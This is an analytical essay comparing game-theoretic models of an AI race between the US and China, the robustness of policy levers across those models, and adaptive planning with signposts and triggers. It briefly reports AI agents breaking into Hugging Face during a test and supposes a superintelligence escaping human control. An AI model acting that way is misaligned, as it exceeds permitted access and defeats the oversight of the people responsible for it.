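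For other ranges, the analyst needs the share of futures in which the gain exceeds a given c. The gain is half the product of two numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, and such a product exceeds s in a share 1 − s + s ln s of cases. Setting s to 2c gives

share of dilemmas at c = 1 − 2c + 2c ln(2c)

for c up to 0.5, and zero above that. Averaged over c from 0 to 0.25, the range used earlier, this formula gives 45 per cent. If the analyst spreads c evenly by ratio from 0.001 to 1, with as many futures between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1, each value of c gets a weight of 1/(c ln 1000) and the average is 61 per cent.

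The next table adds a fourth design and shows the share of dilemmas inside and outside the "Haste wins" box from the earlier scenario search (x below 0.25 and A − B above 0.5). The last column uses the earlier invented policy scores for the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, and treats every future as one of those two games.

| Sampling of c | Dilemmas, all futures | Inside the box | Outside the box | Policy with the highest mean score |
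|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 0 to 1 | 12.5% | 28% | 7% | Unilateral restraint |
| Evenly, 0 to 0.25 | 45% | 93% | 29% | Unilateral restraint |
| Evenly by ratio, 0.001 to 1 | 61% | 81% | 55% | Conditional restraint |
| Evenly by ratio, 0.000001 to 1 | 81% | 91% | 77% | Accelerate |

The last two rows differ only in the lower limit for c. Most experts would call a harm of a thousandth and a harm of a millionth equally negligible, yet the choice between them changes the recommendation from conditional restraint to acceleration. The upper limit matters just as much. When c is spread evenly from zero, the share of dilemmas is about 1 per cent with an upper limit of 10 and about 95 per cent with an upper limit of 0.01.

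Each share measures how much of a region the analyst drew lies on one side of a line. The shares can't be probabilities of a dilemma, because they contradict one another even though nothing about the two countries changed between the rows. They also depend on how the analyst samples the prizes. If the analyst samples A and B separately from 0 to 1 and keeps the cases in which A is larger, the average gap falls from a half to a third, and the share in the first row falls from 12.5 to 8 per cent.

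### Evidence from water planning

Planners call an analysis scenario-neutral if it tests policies in many futures without judging how likely each future is. Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues examined this idea in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (2020), using the Colorado River basin, where hundreds of water-rights holders compete for a limited supply. They sampled river conditions in four ways: around recent history, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the distant past, and across the full range of the other three. The first and last count as scenario-neutral by the usual definition.

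The most important uncertainties and the most robust water users differed between designs. According to a summary in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, the choice of factors to monitor could also vary starkly. That should worry anyone who plans to watch for warning signs in an AI race. But the study ranked water users rather than policies, so it doesn't directly show that a different sample would have changed a plan.

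McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, did rank plans, and their result is more reassuring. They scored 4,611 plans for limiting pollution in an imaginary lake over 18,000 futures, divided into 300 sets. Some sets covered the range of conditions evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and some ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best. The robustness scores often differed by more than 10 per cent between these patterns, but under most criteria the plans stayed in nearly the same order.

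One exception was a criterion that looks only at the best case. Almost every plan could achieve perfect reliability in some future, so tiny differences changed the ranking. McPhail and colleagues also warn that their results are probably specific to the lake. All three patterns used the same limits for each parameter, so the study tested how values were spread within those limits but not the effect of changing them.

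The range of futures considered can change which plan ranks higher. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in airport planning, in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand and worse over a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, a study of reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, used an algorithm to search for new plans under each group of climate scenarios instead of ranking a fixed list, and the plans it found differed in important ways from group to group.

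Rankings tend to stay the same under a new sample when the change raises or lowers every plan's score together. In the race example, however, more dilemmas raise acceleration's mean score and lower the scores of both kinds of restraint, so the ranking of AI policies is likely to change more easily than the ranking of the lake plans did.

Patrick Reed, who worked on the Colorado study, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems and that analysts should also vary the experimental design (Reed 2020, *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*). A critic can answer that somebody must then choose the set of designs, and so on without end. In practice, the analyst can stop when further reasonable designs no longer change the advice, although with only the first two rows of the table she might wrongly have thought she had reached that point.

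### When models agree

Biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether agreement among simplified models is evidence. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended studying a problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify everything else in different ways. If they all give a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Levins called such a result a robust theorem and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

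His example was the claim that species evolve to use a broader range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. Three models supported it: one with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of them, and one that added simple genetics.

Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement between models. In a standard model of population growth, a species that can multiply faster ends up with a smaller average population. A different model, with many predators and prey, gives the same result. But in both models a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, an effect nobody had intended the growth rate to represent. Adding outside predation to the first model can reverse the result. If there is room for 1,000 animals and predators take 10 per cent of the population a year, the population settles at 500 with a growth rate of 20 per cent and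 at 800 with a growth rate of 50 per cent.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the method tries to confirm a claim without data, which could work only in unusual circumstances. One is knowing that at least one of the models is true, because anything they all imply must then be true. Nobody knows that about AI race models, and if the models are all false, they may agree only because they share a false assumption.

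In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that his critics were judging finished models, while he had described model building as a process. He still held that an inference is more reliable when several models jointly support it. He also warned that adding detail can make a model less realistic. Plants need nutrients, but a model that lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. An ensemble with ten named uncertainties carries the same risk, because readers may take the list as complete.

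In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Michael Weisberg treats a robust theorem as a conditional statement: if a common structure is present, a certain result will follow unless something else interferes. For race models, one such statement is that if competitors gain speed by neglecting safety and bear only part of the harm, they will neglect it more than is good for everyone. Agreement among models supports the link between these conditions and the result, but only evidence about companies and governments can show whether the conditions hold.

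Climate scientists face the same question when their models agree. Research groups share ideas and sometimes computer code, and nobody designed the full set of climate models to cover every possibility. According to *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that agreement alone doesn't justify a significant increase in scientists' confidence. Corey Dethier disagrees and argues that agreement among models can confirm a claim just as agreement among experiments does, provided the models vary in suitable ways.

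How much an official gains from consulting several models depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose she thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each of six models has a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer. If their errors are independent and all six support the claim, her confidence should rise to more than 99 per cent. But if there is an even chance that a shared assumption forces all six to give the same answer, it should rise only to 73 per cent, compared with 70 per cent if she had consulted just one model and it supported the claim.

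Race models are closer to the second case. Most have two competitors, or match competitors in pairs, and assume that everyone knows how the risk depends on their choices. Many also derive from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which Abraham and colleagues call foundational.

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral". They leave the size of the prizes and the harm open, but they assume that x is below one half, so that haste always improves a country's chance of coming first. Letting x run from 0 to 1 halves every share of dilemmas in the table, because in the added futures the careful country is the faster one and nobody gains by rushing. If unilateral restraint scores as well in those futures as it does in a coordination game, it has the highest mean in all four rows. Relaxing the assumption about x therefore matters more here than the sampling of c, and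 running several models that all share the assumption would not have revealed this.

*Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes that models in such a set are not independent in the sense that defenders of derivational robustness once required, and that the models' agreement doesn't prove a result true. But it argues that showing robustness has other benefits, such as finding out which assumptions a result doesn't need.

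### Claims that need no weights

Defenders of exploratory modelling can reply to this objection that the method's basic purpose is to show how a policy can fail, which takes only one failing case. At x = 0.2, A − B = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the gain from racing alone is 0.15, which exceeds the harm, so a bare promise to hold back can't last. This result holds under every sampling design, even if the sample doesn't include the case.

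The proof applies only to the model, so officials still have to judge whether those three values are plausible together in the real world. That is easier than agreeing on how likely every combination is. Almost any policy fails somewhere if the ranges are wide enough, so a list of possible failures helps only if people who know the subject take the cases seriously. Finding no failures proves less than finding one, because the search may have missed some. Algebra can sometimes rule them out, as it did by showing that no dilemma is possible when c exceeds half the prize gap.

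A second defence is that dominance arguments need no weights. If one policy does at least as well as another in every future, and better in some, no change in the sampling can make it rank lower. The earlier penalty of 0.05 for racing alone is an example. A promise that could hold in a given future without the penalty can still hold with it, so the penalty can only reduce the number of dilemmas, though the size of the reduction depends on the design. In the first three designs, the share of futures that are dilemmas falls from 12.5 to 8 per cent, from 45 to 31, and from 61 to 42.

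Dominance is rare in practice. None of the three policies in the invented score table dominates another. The penalty stops being dominant once the model includes its drawbacks, such as inspections that leak secrets or a rival that refuses to sign. A policy can also appear dominant only because the analyst has held the rival's actions fixed, which is why the earlier safety advance appeared dominant.

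The third defence is that people can challenge an assumption once they can see it, which matters for the public deliberation that Lempert recommends. Anyone who thinks the range for c is wrong can replace it and rerun the game. Sometimes critics can reweight the existing runs instead. But if the original 10,000 runs spread c evenly from 0 to 1, only about 90 of them lie between 0.001 and 0.01. To match the third design, which puts a third of its futures in that range, those 90 runs would need a third of the total weight.

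This is an advantage over a single unexplained forecast, but it covers only the choices somebody has written down as parameters. The limit of one half on x looks like part of the game's definition, and few readers would think to change it. Publishing the code also helps only those with the time and skill to use it. An analyst can reduce this problem by asking a policy's opponents to set one of the designs before she sees any results.

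### Is refusing to weight the futures a weighting?

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities, take the objection further. They say that declining to weight the futures still weights them implicitly, an objection raised earlier against satisficing shares. On this view, the four designs in the table are four different probability distributions for c. Three of them came from ranges that nobody would have defended as a statement of belief.

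The argument also applies to officials who never count futures. An official who chooses conditional restraint in the earlier two-game example is acting as if the chance of a prisoner's dilemma were between 56 and 70 per cent, whether or not she believes it. A theorem in statistics generalises this to any finite number of futures, showing that a policy is the best choice under some set of probabilities if no other policy or random mixture of policies dominates it.

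Defenders can accept the theorem but deny that it settles much. Even if an observer can find probabilities that match the official's choice, the official may not have had evidence for them. The Bayesian also has to pick a distribution for c, and would face the same four rows and the same disagreement about the lower limit.

The Bayesian argument is still right about any recommendation that rests on a count or an average. It doesn't apply to a threshold at which the best policy changes, because identifying that threshold assigns no probabilities. Officials have to weigh the futures when they choose a policy, but they will know they are doing so.

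### Which claims survive

| Claim about the two-country game | Does it survive? | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to hold back can fail | Yes | The failing case must be plausible |
| No dilemma is possible if the harm exceeds half the prize gap | Yes | The structure of the game |
| A penalty for racing alone never makes a promise less stable | Yes | The penalty must have no side effects |
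| Dilemmas are more common in the "Haste wins" box | Partly | The harm must be unrelated to the speed gained |
| Conditional restraint has the best average score | No | The range and spread of c, and the limit on x |
| Dilemmas make up 45 per cent of futures | No | Every sampling choice |

All four designs support the fourth claim, since the share of dilemmas was higher inside the box in each, but they all repeat the earlier search's assumption that the harm is unrelated to the speed gained through haste. If the harm instead grows with the square of the speed advantage, so that c = 2(0.5 − x)², then 80 per cent of the futures are dilemmas when x is 0.4 and haste gains little speed, but only 20 per cent are when x is 0.1 and haste gains a lot. This reverses the pattern, even though c still lies between 0 and 0.5. Quinn and colleagues single out this assumption of independence, together with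 the choice of ranges, as a point where researchers take a position in supposedly neutral studies.

A single model with one set of values can't support even the "partly" in the table, because it can't show which assumptions a conclusion needs. Many models are less arbitrary in that limited sense, but they can also be more misleading, because "45 per cent of 10,000 futures" sounds like a finding about the world and a single worked example rarely does. An analyst who reports such a share should put the shares from rival designs next to it. In this game, a supporter of restraint and a supporter of acceleration could then see that much of their disagreement is about whether the harm from haste is comparable to the prize or thousands of times smaller, and whether haste saves any time.

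## Which policies hold up across race models

Nobody has yet tested the competing policies in all the main race models and counted how often each one fails. But analysts can compare what the published models imply about each policy lever and see which levers help in most kinds of race.

The next table compares seven models. Five are by Armstrong, Abraham, Roussel, Han and their colleagues, and by Fudenberg and Koh. The other two come from preliminary drafts from 2022. In one, Stafford and colleagues model two rival states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, each state decides whether to wait or deploy it, and how powerful a version to use. In the other, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager rework Armstrong's model so that the best performer usually, but not always, wins.

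"Helps" means the lever lowers the chance of disaster or makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, and "hurts" means the reverse. "Mixed" means the lever can do either, depending on the parameter values. A dash means the model does not include the lever.

| Lever | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery and colleagues | Stafford and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Fudenberg and Koh | Han and colleagues |
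|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about capabilities | Mostly hurts | Mixed | – | – | – | Helps | – |
| Faster safety research | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Helps | Mixed |
| Smaller winner's advantage | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Mixed | Helps |
| Shared belief in the danger | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Verification of conduct | – | – | – | Helps | – | Helps | Helps |
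| Wider lead | Helps | Helps | Mixed | – | Mixed | Hurts | – |
| Higher compute costs for all | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Penalties and rewards | – | – | – | Helps | – | Helps | Mixed |
| Threatened sabotage | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Tallying these entries like votes would be a mistake because some describe a change in the probability of disaster and others a change in which equilibria exist, and each set of researchers explored its own range of values. Some entries also depend on how a policy is translated into a model's parameters. For example, safety research appears in the models by Armstrong and Emery only as a higher µ, which makes capability matter more and corner-cutting less.

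Of the 63 entries, 28 are dashes, so a lever may have a clean record only because few models could have shown it failing.

### The levers that help most often

Reducing the winner's advantage helps in six of the seven models. In the Leuven model by Roussel and colleagues, when the advantage is cut from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched countries can both pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 0.8 rather than 1.6, and they always pause above 5.9 rather than 8.9. Stafford and colleagues found that lower enmity, their equivalent of a smaller winner's advantage, never raises the risk, whereas most of their other parameters can raise or lower it. In Han's model, the reduction helps only if the prize shrinks enough for the returns along the way to matter. The exception is Fudenberg and Koh's model, where sharing benefits can encourage racing if it makes a rival's progress less harmful.

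None of these models covers whether the winner would keep a promise to share. In the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues, suppose the winner promises to hand over 2 of its 10 points. The winner would then get 8 and the loser 4, and the gain from racing alone would fall from 2.4 to 1.2. If the harm from haste is 1.5, mutual restraint can now hold. But if each country sees only a 50% chance that the promise will be kept, the expected gain is 1.8 and both countries race.

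A shared belief in the danger has the most consistent results in the table, but they partly repeat the result for reducing the winner's advantage. In several of the models, behaviour depends only on the size of that advantage relative to the harm a disaster would cause, so increasing the harm has the same effect as reducing the advantage.

Both countries also have to believe that the cost of catastrophe is high. Suppose two level countries in the Leuven model both put that cost at 1, so both race. One of them then concludes from new evidence that the cost is 10, and it pauses. Because the other keeps racing, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 12 per cent. The chance of winning for the country that paused falls from 50 to 18 per cent, so its leaders have a strong reason to ignore the evidence.

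Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a mutual pause also depends on what leaders in Beijing believe, which a poll of Americans can't show.

Verification, or checking whether a competitor is keeping to an agreement, helps in the three models that can represent it, because restraint that depends on a rival's restraint does little good if nobody can detect a breach. In Han's model, verification helps mainly in long races. None of the three models includes an inspector who leaks secrets or wrongly reports a breach.

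### Does openness make a race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. Emery and colleagues trace this to the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. They replace the rule with a decisiveness parameter, m, which controls how much a lead in performance improves a team's odds of winning.

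In the usual form of such a rule, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 2, 73 per cent if m is 10, and almost 100 per cent if m is 100. Armstrong's model corresponds to an infinite m.

When teams learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut corners if they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that the corner-cutting outweighs the caution in a highly decisive race. When luck matters more, public information is often safer. Cutting corners then gains a team less, so most teams that can see where they stand invest more in safety, while teams that know only their own capability can't tell whether the race is close and keep taking risks.

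The disagreement about openness therefore depends partly on how AI progress works. Emery and colleagues expect luck to matter because progress can come from more computing power or from several kinds of improvement in algorithms. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would expect a small lead to become decisive, and so would have more reason to worry about publishing who is ahead.

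Fudenberg and Koh favour openness because it lets a firm respond sooner when its rival starts to race. With the values used earlier, openness affects whether pacing can last only when the hazard is between 2 and 5 per cent a year. Below 2 per cent, pacing cannot last however open the firms are, and at 5 per cent or more it can last however long they hide their progress. They suggest that independent evaluators working inside the firms, such as METR, could shorten the delay before a firm responds.

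In the model, firms' hidden systems are harmless until they are deployed. Real systems can do damage earlier, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Openness might therefore be more useful than the model implies, because it could reveal a dangerous system as well as a broken agreement.

Evaluators could also confirm that each firm is keeping to an agreed pace without publishing its progress. This would give firms the early warning that Fudenberg and Koh want while revealing less about how close the race is. It would work only if every firm trusted the evaluators. A firm that received no confirmation about its rival would know that something was wrong.

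### When safety research backfires

An advance that makes rushing less harmful can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, as the earlier two-country example showed. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in a race that unfolds over time.

In one example with fairly low enmity, one state starts ahead of the other. If deploying the most powerful version available carries less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, both states always deploy it. Above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait and, if they draw level, use only a weaker, safer version. A safety advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful version, raising the overall chance of disaster.

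Safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, because they would deploy their most powerful systems anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share small safety advances until they add up to a large one, or work on making weaker systems safer so that states prefer to use them. If the competitors are already racing, waiting would leave them using dangerous systems without the improvements.

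In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, faster safety research favours pacing. More patient firms are at least as willing to pace as less patient ones, because the worst hazards of a race come later. Analysts could therefore test funding for safety research alongside policies that reward long-term returns.

### Is a larger lead safer?

Export controls and subsidies for chipmakers are partly meant to change who leads and by how much. In the models by Armstrong and Emery, a large and visible lead makes the race safer because neither side gains much by cutting corners. The Leuven model gives a less regular result. The next table shows the chance of catastrophe for different leads, with a winner's advantage of 1 and σ = 0.1. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's capability.

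| Lead | Cost of catastrophe C = 2 | Cost of catastrophe C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 15% | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0 or 15% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1% | 1% |

At C = 2, a lead of 0.1 removes the chance of a mutual pause. The laggard has too little chance of winning a careful race, and the frontrunner isn't far enough ahead to pause alone. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses, and with 0.4, the laggard still races but rarely wins. Export controls that produced a small lead could therefore make the race more dangerous even if much stronger controls would make it safer.

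In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces lets its rival catch up, so it loses more by pacing when its lead is larger. With the earlier values and a constant hazard of 2.5 per cent a year, a leader at the safety threshold keeps racing if it is more than about 2.1 years of full-speed progress ahead, and paces otherwise.

Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard is most dangerous when it hates losing and has a fair chance of winning with the technology it already has. In that case, helping the laggard catch up could make it more careful, and helping the leader get much further ahead could make the laggard give up. They warn governments against treating either policy as the best option, since reducing enmity may work better.

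A large lead offers less protection if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues found that, for plausible parameter values, the danger rises with the loser's share of the risk. Losers tend to be less capable and cut more corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's safety work. Armstrong's model and the Leuven model assume that only the winner's system is dangerous.

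### Penalties, rewards and compute costs

A penalty's effect depends on which behaviour triggers it. In the two-country game by Abraham and colleagues, with prizes of 10 and 2 and a harm from haste of 1, a penalty above 1.4 for racing alone makes mutual restraint stable. But mutual racing is stable too, because the penalty doesn't apply when both countries race. A penalty above 2.4 on any country that races, whether or not the other does, makes mutual restraint the only equilibrium.

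An equal reward for holding back would change behaviour in the same way, but someone would have to pay it every time the policy succeeded. A penalty costs nothing if nobody races, but the two strongest countries would have to accept an enforcer, and the game does not include one.

In Han's model, penalties help or harm depending on the size of the private risk, but participants in the laboratory race did not respond to that risk as the model predicted.

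Abraham and colleagues cite Han and colleagues (2021) on rewards, punishments and sanctions between competitors, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) on manipulating compute costs. None of the seven models in the table includes a price for computing power, so they provide no evidence for or against taxing it. Stafford and colleagues say that if competing became unbearably expensive, a state might deploy a risky system early to end the race, though they expect this to be rare. Raising only the rival's costs would instead change the lead, with the mixed effects described above.

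### Strategies said to be robust

Frelinger and Mueller recommend their AGI Rideout strategy whatever course AGI takes. In the two-country game, it would reduce what the United States loses by coming second. Suppose it raised the American payoff for second place from 2 to 5, and the harm from haste were 2. China would still race because its incentives would be unchanged, and the United States would race too, but the American payoff would rise from 4 to 5.5. The strategy can therefore protect the United States in a race without making the race safer.

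Riding out the transition fails in futures where nobody can survive the disaster, such as one in which a superintelligence escapes human control, and in futures where the winner's lead keeps growing. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, argues that if AI improved itself at machine speed, the strategy might only delay a country's loss of influence. The reviewer adds that Beijing could see stronger defences as preparation for a confrontation, and that Frelinger and Mueller do not show that the strategy would be cheap. An anonymous review has little authority, but analysts could model each of these objections.

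Mazarr and Agachi make a less ambitious proposal. Their *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (RAND, 2025) recommends taking practical, "no-regret" steps now, whether people are optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects. It predicts that some measures that seem unnecessary today will look obvious in hindsight. Others will look wasteful, and officials have to choose before they know which, so "low regret" would be a fairer description of most steps that cost money.

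The essay *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* similarly describes early joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive technology as "zero-regret options". It argues that because no state can be confident of winning, every state has reason to prefer something safer than a race.

The Leuven model partly supports this argument. When σ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives luck a larger role, two evenly matched countries always pause once the cost of catastrophe exceeds 2.2, rather than 8.9. But of the essay's three kinds of joint work, only verification has no adverse results in the table. Shared safety advances can backfire, and none of the models represents defensive technology directly. The essay's author also accepts that one side might eventually become able to dominate the other. That would weaken the case for cooperation just when the losing side was most afraid.

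The best support for coordinated pacing comes from Fudenberg and Koh, who show that it can survive between two firms that care only about profit. It fails if the hazard is too low, if firms can hide their progress for too long in the middle range, or if one firm has a large lead. In the Leuven model, a mutual pause fails between countries that are level in the race if they rate the harm from a catastrophe below 1.6 on the model's scale.

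Cooperation between firms may also be less safe than it sounds. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns to develop AI beyond the safety threshold than by pacing. With the earlier values, this is possible when the hazard is constant at between 2 and 4 per cent a year. An agreement that suits both firms could therefore expose everyone else to a disaster.

According to Fudenberg and Koh, critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot test this because it includes no customers or potential new firms. Roussel and colleagues report the American Enterprise Institute's objection that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. This is a strong objection to a unilateral moratorium, and coordinated pacing answers it only if every serious competitor joins.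 A two-firm model cannot show what happens when a third firm stays out.

Deterrence by sabotage is the hardest of these strategies to judge, because none of the seven models includes it. In the first game by Root, both countries carry out sabotage, rather than being kept from racing by the threat of it. A fuller test would need to include the chance that sabotage makes a country that races alone come second. In a simple extension of the two-country game, with the harm from haste set to 1, a 22 per cent chance is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

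This makes the threat look effective, with little downside, but the extension leaves out mistakes. Each country gets 6 from mutual restraint and 5 from mutual racing, so mistaken attacks cancel the benefit of restraint if their probability multiplied by the loss they cause reaches 1. If a mistaken attack started a conflict in which each country lost 50, a 2 per cent chance of one would be enough. *Analytical Evaluation Report* points out that AI development lacks many of the visible signs of a missile silo or a uranium plant, which makes mistakes more likely.

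The threat may also fail when a government most needs it. Mazarr notes that great powers facing subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes one possible attack, a nuclear explosion high above the sea whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected data centres far inland. The attacker might gamble that its victim would respond with a similar attack rather than one that kills people directly.

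### The best case for acceleration

Restraint loses most clearly when the danger is small, as in the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh with a hazard of 1 per cent a year. They also prove that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level at the safety threshold, but this result requires very impatient firms. With the example's other values unchanged, the discount rate and the hazard would have to total more than 34 per cent a year.

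Restraint also loses to a rival that will race regardless, as in the two-country game. American officials who are confident that Beijing will never slow down therefore have a good reason to accelerate, but in the same model, so does Beijing if it believes the same about Washington.

There is also a safety argument for speed. Stafford and colleagues found that a leader sometimes takes more risk to win before a reckless laggard can cause a disaster. This can make sense if the leader's system is safer than the laggard's and winning ends the competition. It makes much less sense if the laggard deploys its own system anyway, as it can in Emery and colleagues' model.

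Supporters of acceleration can also object that several of these models assume delay does no harm. In the one-round game by Abraham and colleagues, AGI arrives whatever the countries do, and nobody benefits from having it sooner. If haste instead brings medical and economic benefits earlier, and these are worth b to each country when either accelerates, the net harm from haste becomes c − b. With c at 3, a benefit above 0.6 turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, and a benefit above 3 makes mutual racing better for both countries than mutual restraint. Above 3, every policy lever that works by sustaining restraint would leave both countries worse off.

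## Planning changes of course: pathways, signposts and triggers

Every policy lever in the comparison has gaps or fails in some kind of race, so a government that adopts a policy should decide in advance when it would switch to another. Officials choose indicators to watch, called signposts, and for each one they set a trigger, the value at which a planned change of policy begins. They also have to start preparing the next policy early enough that it is ready when the current one stops working, which is hard when AI improves within months and preparations take a year.

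### The assumptions a plan rests on

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the army planning method that RDM later drew on. Planners first find the vulnerable assumptions behind a plan. For each one, they then choose signposts, "shaping actions" to help it hold, and "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of an unreliable car on the evening of a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

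American controls on chip exports are based on the assumption that China cannot make enough advanced chips itself. The output of Chinese chip factories is an obvious signpost. Restricting sales of chipmaking machines is a shaping action, and building defences in case China catches up is a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. One army exercise included a scenario in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Nobody had a reason to fake a UN intervention, but as a signpost it was ambiguous, because even seven in a row would not have proved that the change had happened. Planners would have had to weigh the evidence as it built up.

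Planners can benefit from watching the cause of a change rather than the change itself. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35 per cent. Shell's planners therefore watched for political reform in the Soviet Union, and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of the people who might lead it. A fall in the gas price would have been a clearer signal, but it could have come after Shell had paid for the platform.

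### Pathways and tipping points

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) adds a way to plan the order of actions. Each action has a tipping point, the condition under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date when an action reaches its tipping point, called its sell-by date, varies from scenario to scenario, so planners can agree on the condition while disagreeing about the date.

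The planners then draw a diagram that looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations mark where planners can change to another line. In one illustration, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century, B would last only about five years, and C would last unless one scenario occurred. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible routes.

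Some actions rule out others. The IJsselmeer, a Dutch lake, stores fresh water, and its managers must also protect the surrounding land from floods as the sea rises. They could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dikes, or install large pumps and keep the lake at its present level. Choosing the pumps would rule out raising the lake to store more fresh water.

The plan for London's flood defences, Thames Estuary 2100, is a working example. Its fact sheet, *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), sets a trigger for raising the defences downstream of the Thames Barrier. The trigger is met when the water level that has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any year at Southend-on-Sea reaches 5.24 metres on the national height scale. Officials also follow ten indicators of change, including sea level, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

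On current projections, the Thames Barrier must be upgraded or replaced by 2070. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for choosing an option from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval, and raised the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Even with good sea-level data, the original plan had allowed too little time to prepare. The review found that the options were now closer in cost and benefit, so the agency is keeping all of them open until it decides.

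### A map for US–China competition

The next table sketches a pathway map for the United States. The triggers are invented, and a government would have to test them before relying on them.

| Starting policy | Stops working when | Signpost and trigger | Next policy | What may close for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Attacks outpace American defences | Recovery exercises: essential networks stay down for a week in two exercises running | Coordinated pacing | Very little |
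| Export controls | China can make enough advanced chips | Chinese chip output: it meets half of the leading Chinese developers' needs | Trade the controls for inspections | The controls' bargaining value |
| Coordinated pacing | One side races in secret | Inspectors' access: a refusal lasts 30 days | Accelerate briefly, then offer to resume pacing | Secrecy of anything inspectors leak |
| Acceleration | The danger outweighs the gain from winning | AI's share of AI research: half at any leading company | Coordinated pacing | Control of any model that someone steals or publishes |

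The trigger for export controls comes well before China can meet all its own chip needs, because Beijing would concede little in exchange for chips it no longer wanted. AGI Rideout rules out the fewest options, as Frelinger and Mueller intend, but it could still be too expensive or too weak.

All four routes depend on inspections at some point. If nobody has developed inspection methods that both countries trust, a government that reaches one of these triggers will be unable to adopt the next policy. Work on these methods is therefore the best candidate to start now, whichever policy comes first.

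The signposts should also fit what China is doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that some of the about 80 participants in a discussion at the US Capitol warned against assuming a symmetric race to AGI. China's "AI Plus" strategy emphasises spreading AI through existing industries. American officials who watched only the most advanced models could miss gains China made by using cheaper ones widely, so the map also needs a signpost for adoption.

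### Working back from the lead time

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose a government wants a response ready when AI can complete month-long tasks, or about 167 working hours, and needs 12 months to prepare. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, preparation has to start at

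trigger = 167 hours × 2^(−lead time ÷ doubling time).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are about four months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so the trigger for a one-year lead time is 167 ÷ 8, or about 21 hours. The table shows the triggers for three lead times.

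| Doubling time | 3 months to prepare | 12 months | 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 82 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Four months | 99 hours | 21 hours | 12 hours |
| 131 days | 103 hours | 24 hours | 15 hours |

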